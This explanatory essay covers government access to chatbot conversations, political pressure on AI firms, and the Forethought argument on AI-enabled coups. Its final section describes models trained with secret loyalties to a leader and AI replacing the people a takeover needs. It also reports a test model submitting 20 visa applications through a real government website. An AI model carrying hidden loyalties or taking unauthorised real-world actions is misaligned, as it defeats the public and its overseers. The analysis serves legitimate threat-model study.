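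| Section 702 | A secret court approves general rules each year, and officials choose the targets | Communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans | No, unless the government uses the material against them in court |
| British or Australian order under the CLOUD Act | An authority in that country, under its own law | Conversations, except those of Americans or people in the US | Depends on that country's law |

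OpenAI (2025) likewise asks US authorities for a subpoena, court order or warrant before disclosing account data, and for a warrant or its equivalent before disclosing conversations.

The warrant requirement may be weaker than this policy suggests. The 1986 law lets the recipient of a message share it, and a chatbot company is arguably the recipient of what its users write, unlike an email company, which carries messages to other people. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email. The same reasoning should protect chatbot conversations, but the Supreme Court has never said so.

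A secrecy order bars a company from telling users about a demand for their conversations. A judge can issue one if notice would probably endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee or lead to the destruction of evidence. The FBI can impose secrecy itself when it issues a national security letter, though the company can make the FBI defend the ban in court. Users who don't know about a demand can't challenge it, so they depend on the company to do so.

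The CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that an American company must produce data it controls even if the servers are abroad. An American warrant can therefore require the company to hand over a French user's conversations stored in Ireland. The act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American companies without going through an American court. Britain and Australia have such agreements, which are limited to serious crime.

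### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without an individual warrant. Companies that refuse risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Congress widened the law's definition of covered companies in 2024, and a chatbot provider would probably qualify. It isn't publicly known whether any chatbot provider has received such a demand.

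When an American writes to a foreign target, the agencies collect the American's messages too. FBI analysts have improperly searched this material for information about protesters and politicians, according to Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Collecting chatbot conversations should pick up fewer Americans' messages than collecting email does, because an American who talks only to a chatbot isn't writing to a foreigner. But conversations from a shared account could still include Americans.

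Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, explains that a court had approved the year's rules in March, which keeps collection lawful until 17 March 2027. In April, the House had voted to renew the law until 2029 and to have FBI lawyers, rather than judges, approve searches for Americans' information. The Senate refused to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Supporters then hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before Democrats took over Congress. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that whether this would happen was still undecided as of 18 November.

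Officials argue that requiring a warrant for each search would slow urgent investigations, and that abuses have become rare. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, says more than 99% of the bureau's searches follow the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* counters that the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging the searches. If the court is right, Patel's figure leaves out the searches most likely to break the rules.

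### What police have obtained so far

Requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in 18 months. The table combines OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* with earlier reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. It counts all requests received, including those the companies refused.

| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for conversations | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
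| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed conversations from 84 accounts, a small number for a company whose models more than a billion people use each week. It disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received, so claiming an emergency doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic received two requests for conversations, concerning eight accounts, and disclosed data in response to both. It reports the number of national-security demands it received in 2024 only as a range, from 0 to 99, so outsiders can't tell whether it received any.

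In October 2025, Forbes reported the first publicly known US warrant for a user's ChatGPT prompts, from a child-abuse investigation in Maine. A suspect had told an undercover agent about two of his prompts, and investigators asked OpenAI who had written them. They identified him mainly from other things he had told the agent. The same month, prosecutors charged a man with starting a fire that grew into the deadly Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited an image of a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to create months earlier, and a question he had asked about who is to blame for a fire started by a cigarette.

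An innocent person could have made either request. Chats can show what someone was thinking about, but prosecutors need other evidence to show what that person did.

### When a company goes to the police

Companies also pass on users' data without a demand from police. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, more than 800 times the number of government requests it received for conversations. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, but doesn't require them to search for it.

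Other disclosures are at the company's discretion. The Stored Communications Act lets a company disclose messages if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, more broadly allows disclosure to protect the "rights, privacy, safety, or property" of the company or others. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8* says Anthropic's policy also lets the company give data to the police on a good-faith belief, without a court order, except data from business accounts.

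In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user's account over violent content. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the case didn't meet its standard of an imminent and credible threat. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI later loosened its standard and said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

A lower threshold also produces many more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag 990 of the planners and about a million innocent people, including novelists and people frightened by their own thoughts. Staff would have to read many private conversations to find the real threats, and each mistake could send armed police to an innocent person's home.

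### Data the government can buy

Agencies can also learn a great deal about people by buying commercial data, without asking an AI company for anything. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company. But many apps sell location data to brokers, and government lawyers have argued that agencies may buy what any other customer can. The NSA has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet use. A bill to stop such purchases passed the House in 2024 but never became law.

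Purchased location data usually doesn't include names, but a phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday probably belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. Property records may supply the name. Shopping data and public posts can then suggest the person's religion, health and politics.

An analyst has always been able to profile one suspect. If each profile takes four hours, a million would occupy 2,000 analysts for a year. If a model could produce each one for ten cents, the million would cost $100,000. This difference in labor and expense is behind Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. In a brief supporting the company, civil-liberties groups told the court that agencies "lawfully" collect Americans' data in bulk, including by buying it, according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US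 challenge to security risk label* (2026).

In a November 2026 letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen groups asked Congress to keep the Section 702 renewal out of the defence bill. They want reforms that include a warrant requirement and an end to agencies' purchases from data brokers. The government can arrest people and advertisers can't, which is a reason to stop agencies from buying data that advertisers can buy, though agencies can argue that the difference is odd. Police could still seek a warrant under such a ban.

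Chatbot conversations can reach this market too. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN, a browser extension with millions of users, had been copying their chats with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants and sharing them with a data broker, without needing access to the AI companies' servers.

### What staff can see, and for how long

AI companies generally let authorised staff read conversations to investigate abuse, answer a complaint or comply with the law. Some also have reviewers read conversations to improve their models, unless the user opts out. The companies limit and log this access, but outsiders can't check how well the controls work. Software does most of the monitoring, because staff couldn't read every conversation. Anthropic (2026) says it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year.

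OpenAI keeps deleted chats and its logs of business customers' messages for up to 30 days. Under terms introduced in 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them, and for 30 days otherwise. It can keep a conversation for up to two years if it breaks Anthropic's rules. If human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

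A company may have to keep a chat beyond these periods if someone asks for it before it is erased. Suppose a nurse discusses a leak of patient records with ChatGPT and deletes the chat on 1 March. OpenAI should erase it by the end of the month. But if prosecutors send a preservation request on 10 March, which needs no judge's approval, OpenAI must keep its copy for 90 days while they seek a warrant. Prosecutors can extend this period once. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025.

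### What technical protection can't stop

Deleting a chat eventually protects it from anyone who later gains access to the company's data, such as a hacker or a new owner, but it doesn't remove screenshots or a copy on the user's phone.

With zero retention, the company normally has no stored messages for police to seize. But messages still pass through its servers in readable form, so a court could order the company to record a suspect's future messages as they arrive. The business that built the application may also keep its own copy. Zero retention also makes it harder to detect someone who spreads a dangerous project over many conversations.

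A stronger method is to process messages where the operator can't read them. The user's device encrypts each message so that only a protected part of the server's chip can decrypt it. Before sending anything, the device checks a cryptographic proof of which software is running there. The model processes the message inside the protected area, and the server erases it after replying. Apple has used a similar method for some of its AI features since 2024.

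If this works as designed, an employee with full access to the servers can't read a conversation, and neither can an agency that demands the records. But researchers have broken such protections when they had physical access to the machines, and a government can press a company to change the design. In 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new users in Britain after the government reportedly demanded access. A user can avoid relying on a company's servers by running a model with public weights at home, but police could still seize the computer.

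### The public-safety case and a privilege for AI conversations

Police can argue that a chatbot conversation deserves no more protection than a diary or an email, both of which they can seize with a warrant. Someone planning a poisoning may tell a chatbot what they would never tell a friend. A warrant requires probable cause, and OpenAI's figures show no sign that police use warrants to collect conversations in bulk. Making every conversation unreadable would therefore protect some dangerous people from a fairly careful kind of search. This argument is convincing for individual warrants, but it does not extend to purchased data or Section 702, where no judge examines the evidence against a particular person.

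In June 2025, during the fight over deleted chats, Sam Altman proposed a different limit, an "AI privilege" under which talking to an AI would be like talking to a doctor or lawyer. A legal privilege lets a person keep certain conversations out of court even when they are relevant. In 1996 the Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy, reasoning that people won't seek treatment if they fear their words will become evidence.

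American courts have so far been reluctant to extend existing privileges to conversations with AI. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy had warned that it might disclose users' data to the authorities. The FBI didn't need to ask Anthropic for the exchanges because it had found them on devices it seized from the defendant. But the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a woman who was representing herself, treating it as her preparation for the lawsuit.

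People confide in chatbots about illness, debt and crime, often because they can't afford a professional, so Altman's comparison has some force. But unlike a doctor or lawyer, a chatbot has no professional duty of loyalty to the user and no licence to lose. A privilege for every conversation would also hide a lot of ordinary evidence, such as an executive's request for help disguising a bribe.

OpenAI would also benefit from such a privilege, which it could have used to resist handing over the 20 million chats. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, relied on his ChatGPT conversations when they sued the company over his death. The privilege should therefore belong to the user or the user's heirs, who could waive it, and not to the company. It could cover only requests for medical, psychological or legal help and, like attorney-client privilege, exclude conversations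 about planning a crime.

Even then, it would only restrict what courts can use as evidence. Congress would have to pass separate rules to stop the company from reading the conversations, an intelligence agency from collecting them, or a data broker from selling them.

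## Political parties: pressure, money and favoured owners

Police need a warrant to read a user's conversation, whichever party the user supports. Other government powers over AI companies leave officials more discretion, and a governing party can use that discretion to reward friends or punish opponents. Not every dispute follows party lines. For example, President Trump and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders both want the public to own part of the AI companies. An elected government may also adopt policies that its opponents hate. Government control becomes one party's control when the party's allies can avoid a rule that applies to everyone else, or when nobody outside the party can correct a misuse of power.

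A government is enforcing a general rule if it would apply the same rule to a company with the opposite politics and the company can challenge the decision before an independent body. Otherwise, the ruling party is deciding what the company's model may say. Suppose a Republican administration cancels a contract because the supplier's model flatters Democrats. The decision passes this test only if the administration would do the same to a supplier whose model flatters Republicans, and a judge can examine the evidence.

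### The order against "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies that developers build into models. The complaint had some basis, because in 2024 Google's Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex, and Google apologised.

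The order sets two principles: a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty, and it must be politically neutral. Developers therefore may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies must apply these principles. Before buying a model, they ask the supplier for its usage policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, but they should avoid demanding the model's weights. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules don't bind national-security systems,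 though the memo encourages agencies to follow them there.

The memo is milder than the order. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, but Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reported that the word "woke" appears in the memo only where it cites the order's title. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

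The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then wrote its own contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is less political but gives officials more discretion. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. But the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem.

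No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract under the order. The best test of equal treatment so far involved Grok, which had praised Hitler and looked up Elon Musk's opinions in the month Trump signed the order. In August 2025 a group of advocacy organisations asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it broke the order's principles. A month later the GSA offered Grok for 42 cents per agency. It had already made similar deals for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at $1 per agency. Officials therefore treated companies on both sides alike, mostly by not enforcing the order.

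A supplier that loses a contract for breaking the clause can go to a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims, which would examine whether the supplier broke the terms. A suspension is much harder to challenge because the contract allows suspension without a reason.

### Are the models and their makers biased to the left?

Researchers usually measure a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 11 political tests to 24 models in a 2024 study, and most chatbots scored left of centre. But Paul Röttger and colleagues showed the same year that models often give different answers when they can reply in their own words, so the scores depend heavily on the format.

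In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly every model leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw the slant. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

Anthropic tested models for even-handedness by giving them pairs of opposite requests, such as an essay for a policy and one against it, and comparing the quality of the two replies. In November 2025 it rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, Grok 4 in 96%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model did the grading, though two competitors scored higher than Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have since replaced all five.

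Together, these studies suggest that the models of 2023 to 2025 probably had a modest left slant. They don't show that anyone slanted the models on purpose, which is what the order prohibits. A slant could come from the text a model learns from or from the people who rate its answers during training. People can also mistake accuracy for bias. A model that says Joe Biden won the 2020 election will annoy some Republicans, and one that says nuclear power kills far fewer people than coal will annoy some environmentalists.

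President Trump's complaint was about Anthropic and its leaders as well as Claude's answers. In his 27 February 2026 post ordering agencies to stop using Claude, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and its leaders "leftwing nut jobs". Sacks had earlier accused the company of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. Critics also noted that Anthropic had hired former Biden officials and that Dario Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024. But in 2026 Anthropic also appointed Chris Liddell, who had worked in Trump's first White House, to its board.

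Pete Hegseth demanded "all lawful uses" from every AI supplier, so Anthropic's politics don't explain the original contract dispute well. They better explain the punishment, since one federal court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, though an appeals court rejected a retaliation claim about a narrower measure. No large supplier close to Trump refused the same clause, so nobody knows how he would have treated one that did.

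### TikTok's new owners

In the sale of TikTok's US business, the government influenced who would control an AI system that chooses what millions of people watch. President Biden signed a law in 2024 that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the business or face a ban. Congress feared that China could collect Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

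The law let the president decide whether a sale cut enough ties with China. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his officials negotiated with investors, ByteDance and the Chinese government. There was no public auction. ByteDance and Beijing could each have refused a deal, but any buyer also needed Trump's approval. He announced the leading investors himself.

The TikTok deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, each hold 15% of the new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors, including Michael Dell's family office, hold the rest. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump, and his family also controls the company that owns CBS News. In 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from the Trump family's crypto business. These ties don't prove that Trump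 chose the investors for their politics, since Oracle already stored TikTok's American data. But a buyer who had publicly opposed him would have had good reason not to bid.

The joint venture controls American users' data, which Oracle stores. It also retrains the recommendation system on that data and sets the rules for removing videos. ByteDance supplied the original system and still runs advertising and online shopping. Some members of Congress therefore questioned whether the deal complied with the law's ban on cooperating with ByteDance over recommendations.

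Within days of the sale, users complained that videos criticising federal immigration agents got no views and that they couldn't send the word "Epstein" in private messages. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, announced a review of whether the company was suppressing criticism of Trump. The complaints are weak evidence of deliberate censorship, because a technical failure could have produced the same pattern and people are more likely to notice missing videos when they are political.

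A controlled experiment would be much better evidence. Before the 2024 election, Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi ran 323 tests with automated TikTok accounts. They trained some accounts on Republican videos and others on Democratic ones, then recorded what the app recommended. The Republican accounts received about 12% more videos that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did. The new owners can't be responsible for that result because they hadn't yet taken over, but repeating the experiment would show whether the recommendations have changed since.

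Under the 2024 law, the federal appeals court in Washington can hear a challenge to the president's decision, but whoever sues must show that the decision harmed them personally. A losing bidder might be able to show that, but a user who suspects that the new owners are hiding videos probably couldn't.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives also try to influence the parties. In 2026 they did so mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table combines post-election totals from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* with fundraising figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

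| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main named donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

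Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its win rate is less impressive than it looks. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept, which found that by late October the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, where parties choose their candidates, and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

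The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress as a Democrat. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the primary in June, but OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. In South Carolina, committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Musk spent over $445 million in all, far more than either AI network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about half of that went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won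 nearly every statewide race.

Both networks supported candidates from both parties, and Leading the Future has a separate arm for each. Among their donors, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election and the Brockmans gave $50 million, in each case mostly to Republicans. These figures count against the idea that the industry as a whole leans left. On election night Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, said his party's new House majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". In *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Novak thinks Altman and Amodei dealt with Trump for business reasons and would have dealt with either party. That is consistent with their companies needing government contracts whoever wins.

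American law lets Anthropic and its political opponents spend on the same terms, but this doesn't help people who have no money to spend. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can pay for advertisements without naming its donors, so voters may not know who is trying to persuade them.

Donations don't guarantee that a politician will do what the donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. But it is easier for donors to block a federal law than to get one passed. A bill normally needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, so an industry can stop one by persuading 41.

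### The White House Accord and its overseers

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to make an internal team responsible for ensuring that the monitoring works. Each also promised to have an independent auditor assess the company, and to appoint an independent board committee to receive the results and make sure problems are fixed.

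The accord treats xAI and Anthropic alike. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor chosen by the government and no standard way to test a model, so a company could hire a lenient auditor. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Musk also decides who sits on the board, and so who can sit on the committee that reads the audit.

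Government oversight falls to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has no fixed term, and the president can dismiss him without giving a reason. A company with friends in the White House could try to stop an investigation by complaining to Trump.

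Several of the officials involved have opposed Anthropic or have ties to its opponents. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon and wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic, is designing the system companies will use to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Sean Cairncross, who pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable 5, will help Clayton run the working group on the accord. Scott Kupor, another leader of the task force, was a managing partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm. Sacks leads the council that will study AI's risks for the task force, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

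The task force's first case also involved Anthropic. A model the company was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The warning was reasonable, but if officials punish the companies that report first, others will learn not to report.

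Disclosure was still voluntary in early November, but Clayton says the task force is considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If it did, Anthropic would have to report its most embarrassing failures to officials it had fought in court.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. It can demand documents and testimony, and a company can ask a court to limit those demands. Congress designed the FTC to include members of both parties, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Clayton's task force.

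Trump's supporters can reply that a president who won an election should choose the people who oversee AI, and that an official he can't dismiss wouldn't be accountable to voters. This is a fair argument about who should set AI policy, but it is less convincing about who should decide whether a particular company broke the rules, because voters can't judge a secret incident report and the president may have a grudge against the company or a friend who owns its competitor.

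### What each party leaves to the next

A party that creates a new power over AI companies should expect its opponents to use it. The Biden administration set up a small office in the Commerce Department to test AI models. Under Trump it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials say in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and one director lost the job within days of being hired. Critics worry that politics will affect its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money than its current $10 million a year.

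Republicans have also created a power that Democrats later used. Trump signed the export-control law of 2018, and four years later Biden's Commerce Department used it to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In August 2022 the department sent Nvidia the same kind of letter that took Fable 5 offline in 2026.

The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 will be able to demand documents from AI companies. Senator Ed Markey said the companies would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Investigating what the companies gave Trump and what they got in return would be ordinary oversight. The investigation would look much more partisan if congressional committees questioned Musk and Brockman but ignored Anthropic, which spent $40 million on a political committee that helped to elect several Democrats.

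The budget office's memo on "woke AI" expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it, but the GSA's clause has no end date and could still be in force when the next president takes office in January 2029. A Democratic administration could then use it to suspend Grok for "unsolicited ideological content". Anthropic has requested a rehearing of the ruling that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it. If the ruling stands, a Democratic secretary of war could try the same argument against xAI.

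## Could a few people use an AI company to take power?

Voters can remove a party that misuses its power over AI companies, as long as elections still decide who governs. A more serious danger is that a few people could use such a company to put themselves beyond the reach of elections, courts and dismissal. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. They are writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and they concede that AI in 2025 fell far short of that.

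### The argument

Their case rests on four premises:

1. Taking or keeping power illegitimately has always required many people's cooperation, and those people can refuse.
2. Advanced AI could do their work instead.
3. A leader could make AI loyal to himself, openly or in secret.
4. A few people could have the most capable AI to themselves.

If all four hold, a very small group could take over a country, even an established democracy.

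Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely face coup attempts. Their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Dictators also need soldiers to protect them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. A ruler who could replace all these people with AI would have much less reason to keep them content.

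AI systems can become openly loyal to a leader without anyone plotting to seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under threat hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. A model can also have a secret loyalty, meaning that someone has trained it to covertly serve one person or group against its apparent users. Once AI does most of the research at an AI company, the chief executive might plant a secret loyalty without any employee knowing, and each generation of models could train it into the next.

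Exclusive access to a far better model is dangerous even if no army or ministry uses AI, because whoever has it could plan, persuade and hack better than everyone trying to stop them. The danger would remain if companies learned to make their models do exactly what they are told, since an obedient model is more useful to a plotter than an unreliable one.

### A company head, a head of state, or both

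The head of an AI company controls how its models are trained, so he is best placed to make them secretly loyal to him. But he has no army and no legal authority outside the company. He could gain military force only if the military bought AI systems that already served him, or if his company became rich and automated enough to build its own weapons. Either would take a much bigger technical lead than any company has today. He would also have to keep his colleagues from stopping him, and their power to remove him varies by company. Four directors can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, but SpaceX's founder can be removed only if he votes for it.

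A head of state already has legal authority and the armed forces, and can demand access to the best models on national-security grounds. He may not need secrecy, because he can openly ask people to obey him. He could also increase his power without a coup, using cheap AI labour to enforce neglected laws against his opponents, watch far more people than human staff could, and replace officials who might refuse an order or report it. Political scientists call this gradual removal of checks on a leader backsliding, and it may never involve troops.

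Forethought mostly treats the two leaders separately, but its premises also suggest what they could do together. The president could keep regulators and prosecutors away from the company, and the company head could supply a model that doesn't refuse. In 2026 the two sides were still checking each other, as when Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline. A partnership would remove both checks. It would also be unstable, since the president could have the company head arrested, and the company head could supply AI that secretly served his own interests. Each would want experts he trusted to inspect the models, and any of those experts could expose them both.

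### Do coups need many people?

Sceptics can fairly object that the argument exaggerates how much cooperation coups have required. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. But this makes the danger greater, because a plotter's AI would have to replace only a small force and convince everyone else that resistance was hopeless.

After taking power, the new ruler would still need people to run the power stations, hospitals and tax offices. A general strike could bring the ruler down unless machines could do that work too. A brief seizure of power therefore requires much less automation than a lasting one.

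### Is AI capable enough?

No AI system in 2026 could replace an army or a civil service. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, though Anthropic was delegating more and more of that work to it.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's finding that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, but it found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year.

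These figures are uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up. It also reports that staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The models were not improving nearly 12 times as fast, so either the staff overestimated their productivity or something else, such as a shortage of chips, was limiting progress.

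Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at roughly twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. It said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reading is reasonable, since 1.9 times is close to twice and AI was probably helping somewhat before October 2025.

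The danger of a coup depends partly on whose work AI takes over first. Soldiers are hard to replace because that requires robots that don't yet exist in useful numbers. AI researchers seem likely to be replaced much earlier, and they are the people most likely to notice if someone planted a secret loyalty in an AI system. The objection that AI isn't capable enough is sound for now, but it will probably stop being true inside AI companies years before it stops being true anywhere else.

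### Would armed forces give up human command?

Military officers have good reasons to refuse machines controlled by one person. Such machines would take away the officers' authority, and a single security flaw could let an enemy take control of them. Armies also test equipment carefully and understand chains of command better than any software company. For the next few years, these are probably the best reasons to doubt that anyone could stage a coup with military AI.

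Forethought replies that a war, or the fear of losing one, could persuade commanders to accept weak safeguards, and that a plotter wouldn't need the whole army. The secretary of war could also rewrite the Pentagon's rule on human judgement over the use of force. Human command makes a sudden military coup much harder, but it does little to stop democratic backsliding, because a leader can dismantle the courts and the electoral commission without robot soldiers.

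### Are rivals and open models close enough behind?

If several companies have equally good models and the public can download one nearly as good, no small group has the best AI to itself. This was roughly the situation in 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept overtaking one another. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months on general benchmarks.

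The gap was wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for seizing power. In the July 2026 government tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models at exploiting software flaws.

Such comparisons also usually leave out models that companies have not released. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had finished training three models that only insiders could use, the first in July. A lag of the same length also matters more as progress speeds up. If a company improves 1.9 times as fast as it used to, a rival three months behind is missing nearly six months of progress at the old pace.

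Governments can narrow access further, as the Commerce Department did when it listed the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5. The department had a security reason for the list, but a future official who wanted the best hacking tools for his own side could give the same reason.

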